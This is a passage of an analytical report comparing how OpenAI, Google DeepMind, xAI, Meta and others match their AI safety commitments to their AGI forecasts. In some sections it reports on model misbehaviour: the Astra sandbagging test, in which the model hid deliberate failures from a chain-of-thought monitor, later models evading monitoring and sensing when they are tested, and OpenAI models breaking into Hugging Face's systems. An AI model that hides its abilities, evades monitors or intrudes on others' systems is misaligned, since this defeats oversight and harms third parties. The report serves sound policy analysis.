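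These leaders were also mostly predicting when the technology would arrive, not whether their own company would build it first. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds AGI within two years, and four companies are equally likely to win. Each then has a 20% chance of building it first, so the clause applies to none of them. If "success" means building AGI first, the clause would almost never apply in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI wrote it for. If "success" means reaching AGI within two years, several rivals could qualify at once, and OpenAI did not say which one it would help.

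OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether that rival is ahead. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it partly over safety, but OpenAI can say that it is ahead of Anthropic. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first and the promise no longer has any effect.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI cited the clause as evidence that its structure gave it good incentives. It left the clause out of the new principles it published on April 26, 2026. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called it a 180-degree shift. But the OpenAI Charter, including the clause, was still on the company's website in June, so both statements of its principles were public.

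Altman had hinted at a reason on his blog earlier in April. According to Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the answer was to share the technology so that no one has the ring. On that view, joining the leading project would be a mistake because it would put AGI in fewer hands. The argument is coherent, but OpenAI's main worry in 2018 was the race, which it planned to end by helping the leader.

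### Four years to control superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment research, Jan Leike. The company wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade and that nobody knew how to control AI much smarter than people. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. The short timeline clearly strengthened this commitment, because OpenAI gave the forecast as its reason and attached a deadline and a budget.

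The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale. People would eventually have to supervise AI smarter than themselves, so the team first studied whether a weak model could train a stronger one. In experiments published in December 2023, it trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers where the two models disagreed, GPT-4 performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better than the weaker model but well below its own full ability. The approach worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI also set up a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers.

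In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work in reporting that the team never received its fifth of the computing power and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

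Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the budget was fixed in 2023 while the problem grew with each new model. As an illustration, if OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its mid-2023 chips and its total had then tripled every year, those chips would have been 0.7% of the total by mid-2026.

The four years would have ended in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher. Under the 2023 plan, the team would try to automate alignment research before any other kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That may be true, but safety research would then be automated no earlier than other AI research.

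### The thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI self-improvement, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The current version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it follows California and EU law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The contents of this legal document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, list four risk tiers, including one for loss of control but none for self-improvement. The thresholds for automated research are therefore part of the voluntary framework:

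- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with security that meets its High standard.
- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a superhuman research scientist. The other would be a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard.

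High-standard security makes a model harder to steal, but it doesn't limit how quickly OpenAI can use the model to build a better one. The framework therefore addresses the speed of research mainly at the Critical level.

The fivefold figure means OpenAI would reach its Critical threshold late. A doubling would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of Critical. But OpenAI would have to halt at its threshold, while Anthropic mostly has to report at its own.

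The second sign would also come late because the speed-up must last for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as the shortened time for one. If "several months" means three, the company would produce about three new generations before it could confirm the speed-up and had to stop. That much progress would have taken fifteen months at the 2024 pace. A superhuman research scientist could trigger the halt sooner, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has no criterion for telling one apart from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

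OpenAI could get part of the fivefold speed-up by buying chips. In the earlier square-root illustration, the product of research output and computing power must rise 25-fold for the pace to rise fivefold. AI would have to multiply research output by 25 if computing power had stayed at its 2024 level, but only by 2.5 if computing power had grown tenfold. OpenAI's real figures may be quite different, but the more chips it buys, the less its models have to improve before it reaches Critical.

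### The research intern arrives

Altman called both of OpenAI's goals "plausible" when he announced them in October 2025, and said they had been the main focus of its research programme, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information treated the dates as a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The dates are therefore partly forecasts as well as targets, so OpenAI would have less excuse for not having safeguards ready by then.

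On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference later that month (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

OpenAI reported that before June, its coding agents had worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. The agents succeeded more often than in January, but over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

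Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published its own assessment. It also pointed out that most of the evidence was about spending. That is fair, since hours and dollars measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much research they produce. OpenAI acknowledged that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these figures. Still, "intern" is a modest word, and it fits an assistant that needs help with half of its day-long tasks.

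Three days earlier, OpenAI had rated Astra below the High threshold for self-improvement in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one test, Astra had to solve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It solved 78%, which was below the level OpenAI associates with High. The other tests covered writing efficient code for OpenAI's hardware, training a small language model, improving an existing model and solving machine-learning competition problems.

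The two announcements are consistent, because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. But the difference is small, and telling the two apart takes a lot of judgement. By August the typical researcher had more than one assistant's worth of agent hours. If those hours had been as valuable as a good engineer's, OpenAI would have crossed the High threshold. None of the five tests measures that value directly. OpenAI also described no outside test of self-improvement in the card, although outside groups tested Astra's biological and hacking abilities.

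OpenAI crossed the threshold ten weeks later. In its November 17 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it called the model the first it was deploying externally that met High for self-improvement. The wording leaves open whether an internal model had met it earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

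OpenAI was largely ready for this step, mainly because it had prepared for other dangers. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was already treating that family of models as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk in July. When GPT-6.2 Astra then reached Critical for hacking, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored everything it did with tools, and tested its alignment before staff could use it. These measures go beyond what the framework requires for High self-improvement. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had crossed the threshold and thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks had some value, but he did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most.

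### The researcher due in March 2028

| | Research intern | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| OpenAI's description | Does well-defined tasks under human direction | Delivers larger research projects autonomously |
| Threshold it would probably reach | Just below High | High, and possibly Critical |
| What the framework requires | High-standard security at High | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
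| Position in late 2026 | Announced September 6; a model met High in November | Not built; Critical safeguards for self-improvement unspecified |

The description in the last column comes from Pachocki, quoted in Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Such a system would easily pass High. It would not have to be superhuman, so it might not show the first sign of Critical. But OpenAI could run thousands of copies day and night, which together might produce a fivefold speed-up even if none was better than a good human researcher. Pachocki's word "autonomously" also suggests full automation, though OpenAI now describes a researcher that works under human supervision. If OpenAI meets its goal, it should be prepared to reach Critical at about the same time.

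OpenAI is not yet prepared for automated research. It has published a date for the capability but none for the safeguards. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, the company never defined what would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI conceded in September that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, and that it could not assume safety research would keep up.

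If the safeguards took twenty months, like Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, OpenAI would have had to define them by July 2026 to have them working in March 2028. OpenAI's experience with hacking suggests they could take less time. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and 27 days later, on September 3, it released the model with new safeguards. But OpenAI had begun tightening its controls in July, and security engineers already knew how to isolate computers, encrypt files and restrict access, while nobody has a comparable list of proven measures for AI that improves itself.

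One of OpenAI's main defences, monitoring its models' chains of thought (the written reasoning they produce before they act), is also getting weaker. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI told the model to fail some questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such cheating reliably.

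Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result shows what it can do rather than what it tends to do. But OpenAI relies largely on testing to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and a model that hid its ability could cross the Critical threshold unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

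A company without safeguards can still keep its promise by stopping, and OpenAI has shown that it will stop some work. After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it paused for two weeks one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment. But this kind of pause may do little to slow a company down, as data from the restrictions on Astra show. In the week after August 7, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers found other work for the chips, and increased use by other models replaced about 85% of the loss.

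Halting only the one model is reasonable for hacking, since the danger came from one very capable model. It would do little to slow self-improvement, because OpenAI could halt work on a Critical model, move its chips and its AI researchers to the next project, and continue research almost as fast as before. To slow self-improvement, OpenAI would have to apply the framework's requirement to "halt further development" to its whole research programme.

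### If a rival gets there first

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

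This argument works best for weapons. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a careless company's model, a second model with the same ability may add little danger, so strict safeguards on it would prevent little harm. The argument is much weaker for self-improvement. If a rival has started an uncontrolled cycle of AI building better AI, a second cycle at OpenAI adds another chance of losing control and puts more pressure on everyone else to hurry. Applied honestly, the second condition should therefore rule out most adjustments at Critical.

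But OpenAI makes that judgement itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The leadership would be deciding just after a competitor had taken the lead in the industry's most valuable technology. The clause also reverses, in one respect, the 2018 Charter, which gave OpenAI a reason to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has a reason to consider lowering its safeguards if such a rival is careless.

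The exception also gives OpenAI less freedom than some critics suggest. Anthropic need not delay when a strong competitor has weak safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead. In the same position, OpenAI must still meet its own standard unless it satisfies all four conditions and is willing to say so publicly.

### Is gradual deployment a safety strategy?

OpenAI has long argued that short timelines can make AI safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that many of its staff thought the safest future combined an early AGI with a slow takeoff, meaning gradual progress from AGI to superintelligence. If AGI arrives early, the world has fewer spare chips that AI could use to improve suddenly, and companies have time to learn from each model. OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The 2026 principles continue this policy of "iterative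 deployment", on the grounds that society needs to deal with each level of capability in turn.

The Astra release gives this view some support. OpenAI monitors the public version with a system based on one it had built for its own staff after watching how its models behaved. It could hardly have designed that internal system in 2023. The company makes a similar case for flexible rules. It describes the framework as a guide for spotting progress and planning a response, and expects its view of the necessary safeguards to change as it learns more about the risks.

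The argument about chips has become weaker. When OpenAI gave its dates for automated research, it also announced plans for $1.4 trillion of computing capacity, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. If its automated researcher arrives in 2028, it will have far more chips to run on than one built in 2023 would have had, which makes a fast takeoff more likely. Gradual release is also less useful against this danger, because AI would speed up research inside the company before the public saw the resulting models. OpenAI has decided to publish data on its own research, which helps with this problem more than another product launch would.

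Several former employees think OpenAI uses flexibility to demand less of itself. Miles Brundage, who had led its policy research, objected in March 2025 when the company attributed its cautious 2019 release of GPT-2 to outdated thinking. He considered that release a good example of gradual deployment, and warned that OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would act. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, noticed that the April 2025 framework no longer required tests of many fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular use), and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also warned readers not to rely on that list. Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, told a court that he had come to see the Charter as a smokescreen to attract idealistic staff. He works for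 a competitor, but the Charter's missing clause makes his complaint harder to dismiss.

Outside experts have also questioned how OpenAI applies its rules. After the Hugging Face incident, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Thirteen days after that report, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, so an attack on a real company had raised the question before OpenAI's tests settled it. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is vaguer than the one for hacking, and most of the evidence would come from inside OpenAI, where outsiders like Wildeford would be much less likely to see it.

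## Do Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI match their commitments to their forecasts?

Google DeepMind's commitments only partly match its leaders' forecasts, and xAI's and Meta's hardly match at all. Google DeepMind has thresholds for automated AI research and recommends a level of security for each. But it has not published a schedule for building that security, although Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Musk's timelines are the shortest of the group, yet xAI finished its safety policy more than three months late. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta's AI had begun to improve itself, but the framework Meta had published that February did not cover this danger.

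### Was Google DeepMind's framework ready in time?

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* dates the first version to May 17, 2024, and lists its risk areas as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to appear. Few companies have compared a date for their safeguards with a forecast so directly. In the autumn of 2024, Hassabis still thought AGI was about ten years away at the earliest, so the plan appeared to leave years to spare.

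The company seems to have met its aim for testing. The second version of its framework took effect on February 4, 2025, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, and added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. The company also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that March, for dangerous abilities, including AI research, and found that the model had not reached any of the framework's critical levels.

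The public had to wait for those results. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a safety report. In July 2023, Google had promised the White House to publish one for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The missing report doesn't prove that Google DeepMind missed its aim, since tests can protect people even if their results aren't published. But in early 2025 outsiders could not tell whether the company had met that aim.

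### The thresholds for AI research

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, which the company published on April 17. It has two critical levels for AI research, each with a recommended level of security based on RAND's scale:

- **Acceleration:** developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Google recommends Security Level 3, which may include measures that stop any one person from getting at the model's weights alone.
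- **Automation:** the model can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends Security Level 4, which may also include isolating the weights and strengthening the data centres.

In its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained that it has separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research because either capability alone could increase risk, although the two would probably appear together. One of its worries is that AI could improve too fast for human oversight and governance to respond.

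Google would probably reach its acceleration threshold later than Anthropic reached its own. Google's threshold concerns progress that has already happened, while Anthropic could declare its threshold met in November because of what it expected from future models. The current version of Google's threshold also gives no figure, though the February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration.

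Google's automation threshold is stricter than Anthropic's on cost. Models that cost four times as much as the researchers they replaced would meet Anthropic's cost limit but not Google's. The phrase "any team" could also mean either one team or every team, and a model that can replace one team might arrive well before a model that can replace every team.

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, which should flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may also test more often, or adjust the alerts, if progress is so fast that the safety margin looks too small. A forecast of rapid progress is therefore a reason for Google to test sooner, though its framework doesn't specify a rate of progress that would require earlier testing.

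Version 3.1 also added a lower "tracked" level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Google must periodically assess the risk from these models, including from high-risk uses inside the company.

A short timeline causes the most trouble for security. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to decide on its safeguards. Waiting lets Google use the latest knowledge of the threats, but any safeguard it hasn't started by then will be late by the full time it takes to put in place. Hassabis defines AGI as having all human cognitive capabilities, so it should be able to do an AI research team's work. If he is right about 2028 or 2029, Google needs Level 4 security within two or three years, and perhaps sooner.

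Suppose Level 4 security takes 20 months, as long as Anthropic took to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place. In January 2026, Hassabis spoke of five to 10 years. With a median wait of five years, the simple model from the first section gives a 21% chance that automation arrives before the security is in place. With a median of 30 months, the middle of his October forecast, the chance is 37%. Google has not published a plan to put the security in place faster.

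Google reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold between yearly reviews. In a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that extreme case, Google might review its framework only once before superintelligence arrived.

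### Safeguards chosen for 2030

The best evidence that a short timeline shaped Google's safety work is a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, which favours safeguards that can be added quickly because powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Google's framework cites the paper as a source of possible safeguards against misuse and against AI that pursues its own goals. Those against AI pursuing its own goals include limiting what a model can do, monitoring it and passing suspicious cases to people, auditing it, and training it to share its developers' aims. The forecast therefore seems to have influenced which safeguards Google would use, though the framework doesn't commit Google to any particular one.

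Legg's and Hassabis's latest estimates are slightly earlier than 2030. A change of one or two years probably wouldn't disrupt plans for monitoring software and new training methods, because engineers can add them to an existing model. Level 4 security is harder to bring forward because it may involve changes to data centres.

### How Google's security depends on its rivals

Google argues in its framework that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant organisation provides similar protection. It recommends Level 4 security for automated research but says this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Two months earlier, Anthropic had similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

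Google's rules for accepting risk give it more freedom than these statements suggest. It can keep developing or deploying a model that has crossed an AI research threshold if the model's security reaches the recommended level, or if Google judges the security adequate. One of its examples of adequate security is protection at least as strong as that of similarly capable models. If rivals had automated their research behind Level 2 security, Google could apparently do the same and still comply with its framework. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to announce that it was lowering its requirements and keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals'.

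Google is more careful about safeguards on how people use a model. For weapons and hacking, it can consider whether other public models already offer the same help with weaker protection, but it leaves this factor out for AI research. That is sensible, because a rival losing control of its model would not make it less dangerous for Google to lose control of its own. Google requires these safeguards before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but it can keep developing the model while it builds them.

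*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, considers version 3.1 an improvement overall, partly because of the new tracked levels. But it calls the governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. It also says that this was the only version released without a press release. Google DeepMind instead described the changes in a passage added to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

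### Is AI speeding up Google's own research?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

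This finding bears directly on the acceleration threshold, for which Google may use its own rate of progress as evidence. For most dangers, Google has to allow for outsiders who might try harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities, but it does not expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

The 88% figure is compatible with TechSpot's headline, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, because AI can write most of the lines while a person decides what they should do. If every change had once taken the same effort, automating the 12% that needed nobody would let the same staff make only about 1.14 times as many changes. To double their output, they would also have to spend 43% less time on each remaining change. That is quite possible with good coding tools, so the steady index is better evidence against a large speed-up than the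 88% figure is.

Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression in his November 29 interview with the Financial Times. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the lab's stronger competitive position. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu, who was appointed in August, also said that Google still aims to reach AGI first and that it will not remove human oversight completely.

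Both statements can be true. Kavukcuoglu was explaining better models and more frequent releases, while the October report was about the overall pace of progress in AI research. A company can release models twice as often without its best model improving any faster. "Recursive self-improvement" is also a loose term. 羅's explanation of it includes AI that helps write code, design experiments or analyse results, which is close to the report's finding that AI was automating parts of the research. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could also be a major reason progress has stayed steady instead of slowing.

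The two accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon. Google's report attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisation, whereas Kavukcuoglu attributed much of Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement. He may have had later models in mind, such as Neon, which Google released on November 18. The incentives also differed. A finding of substantial acceleration would have put Google at a threshold for which it recommends costly security, while a company racing to reach AGI first can benefit from telling investors and recruits that its AI is building better AI.

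If Kavukcuoglu is right, Google already meets one part of its threshold, because it has used AI to accelerate AI development. Google must still judge whether progress is "substantially" faster, which the threshold doesn't define with a number. Google could make that judgement easier to check by publishing the index over time, along with its estimate of how much of each gain came from AI.

Outsiders have less evidence about Google than about Anthropic, where METR could study internal data. Google's Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, but none for AI research. The report's conclusion that research had not significantly accelerated is plausible but depends mostly on Google's own measurements.

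### xAI's late policy

Musk has predicted that AI will be smarter than any human by 2027 at the latest. In October 2025 he also put the chance that xAI's Grok 5, then in development, would be AGI at 10% and rising. If he believes these forecasts, he must think xAI has the least time of any company to prepare.

xAI published a draft of its Risk Management Framework on February 10, 2025, and planned to release an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. The company missed its deadline and published the finished policy on August 20, 102 days late. In the meantime, on July 9, it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report.

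The delay is hard to reconcile with Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 he had given a timeline of two years. About fourteen months of it remained when xAI published its draft, and the company took more than six of those months to finish the document. The same delay would have mattered much less at a rival that expected AGI in ten years.

xAI's August policy covered malicious use and loss of control but set no threshold for automated AI research. For loss of control, xAI relied partly on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI considered a model acceptable if it lied less than half the time. Even a strict limit on lying would not measure the model's capabilities, so this rule would not require stronger safeguards as AI approached the superhuman level that Musk predicts.

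In its December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies, METR did not list xAI among those that had conditions for halting development, rules on how often to test, or a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Perhaps Musk doesn't take his own dates literally. If so, xAI's policy is less inconsistent with what he believes, but the public can learn little from his forecasts about what xAI expects.

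### Meta's framework and self-improvement

In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg gave no date for superintelligence but wrote that the rest of the decade would probably determine the technology's path. He thought superintelligence was in sight, and his first reason was that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published five months earlier, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It had no threshold for automated AI research, so it would not have required Meta to respond even if Meta's AI had begun to improve itself much faster.

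The framework was fairly firm about the dangers it did cover. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk, and METR counts Meta among the companies with conditions for halting development. However, the word "uniquely" can work like a competitor clause, because Meta could argue that its model was not unique if another company's model already gave the same help with a weapon.

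Meta has since updated its policy, and it tested Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026, under an Advanced AI Scaling Framework that covers risks including loss of control. Loss of control is closer to the danger in Zuckerberg's letter, but it is a different problem from automated research. A model could follow every instruction and still double the pace of AI research, which would leave people less time to prepare for its successors.

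Meta does set dates for the use of AI in its own engineering. TechSpot reports that internal documents from the fourth quarter of 2025 show the company wanted AI agents to help with 55% of code changes in some groups. Coding with an assistant is far from automated research, but Meta could measure whether it had met this target. Meta's 2025 safety framework had no comparable target for building safeguards.

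### Microsoft and Amazon

Amazon and Microsoft both cover automated research in the safety frameworks they published in February 2025. Amazon treats it as a separate critical capability, while Microsoft includes it under advanced autonomy. METR lists Microsoft's policy, but not Amazon's, as including conditions for halting development. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in February 2026 that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027. That September, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training,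 but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. If Suleyman's forecast is right, the code may have little time to influence models before AI automates most office tasks.

### The companies side by side

| Company | Shortest recent forecast | Threshold for AI research | Dated commitments | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or in 2027 | None in the August 2025 policy | Updated policy due May 2025, published in August | None known |
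| Anthropic | Powerful AI in 2027 or 2028 | Doubled pace, or AI that can replace research staff | Roadmap goals up to July 2027 | Must delay only if it has a clear lead or all close rivals are careful |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (a target) | High and Critical | None for the Critical safeguards | May lower requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
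| Google DeepMind | Even odds of minimal AGI by 2028; AGI in 2028–29 | Acceleration and automation | Framework in place by early 2025; yearly reviews | May accept security that matches its rivals' |
| Meta | Superintelligence "in sight", no date | None in the 2025 framework | None known | Implied by "uniquely enable" |

Short timelines don't consistently go with stronger or weaker safety commitments. xAI has the shortest timelines but one of the weakest policies, while Anthropic has shorter timelines than Google DeepMind and more dated safety goals. Competitor clauses seem to go with demanding requirements more than with short timelines, since a company that has promised little has less need of an exception. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have demanding requirements or recommendations for AI that automates research, and all three have left themselves some room in case their rivals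 do less.

Even a neat match between forecasts and commitments would be weak evidence, because only three companies in the table have a clear threshold for AI research. Rankings of those three by forecast and by strictness would agree by chance one time in six. The forecasts also concern different things, from an automated researcher to AI smarter than any human, so even the order of the rows is debatable.

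The companies also did not write their policies independently. Google's framework cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's among its influences. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published or updated their frameworks in the first half of February 2025, around the summit when the Seoul pledge was due. Their leaders had very different timelines, so the shared deadline explains when the frameworks appeared much better than any forecast does.

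Following a single company over time avoids some of these problems. Hassabis's estimate shortened, lengthened and shortened again between autumn 2024 and October 2026. Google added tracked levels to its framework in April 2026, three months after he spoke of five to 10 years, and the April version was still in force after he shortened his forecast in October. The framework and the forecasts have so far changed largely independently, though two months is very little time to rewrite a safety policy in response to a new forecast.

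## What did the 2026 calls for a slowdown commit the companies to?

The calls for a slowdown committed Anthropic to a few modest steps, which it can change on its own, and committed the other companies to very little. By early December 2026, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. All stronger measures were proposals that needed a law or an agreement among rivals. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and OpenAI wants all the leading companies to limit how capable superintelligence becomes.

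### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In its June report on AI that builds AI, Anthropic wrote that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete alone had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take them 12 hours. Anthropic expected that if the trend held, models could do tasks that take people several days in 2026 and several weeks in 2027. The 2026 forecast has held up, since in November METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours, or about three working days.

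That summer, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed an open letter on pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the signers as asking governments to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. They signed as individuals, and their signatures did not bind their employers.

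Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one commentator who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car, or at least not one that nobody can turn off. Another commentator quoted there liked the idea but had no idea how to measure the speed limit. In December, the companies were still arguing about how to measure it.

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described OpenAI's appeal for a slowdown in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published on September 9. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). That condition means OpenAI need not slow down until its rivals do.

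Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on September 12, and Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it. Their endorsements made the idea of a slowdown respectable but did not commit OpenAI or xAI to anything.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

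The accord covers how companies supervise their work, and a company could apparently follow it in full while speeding up. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, and later wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside companies.

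### Amodei's case for slowing down

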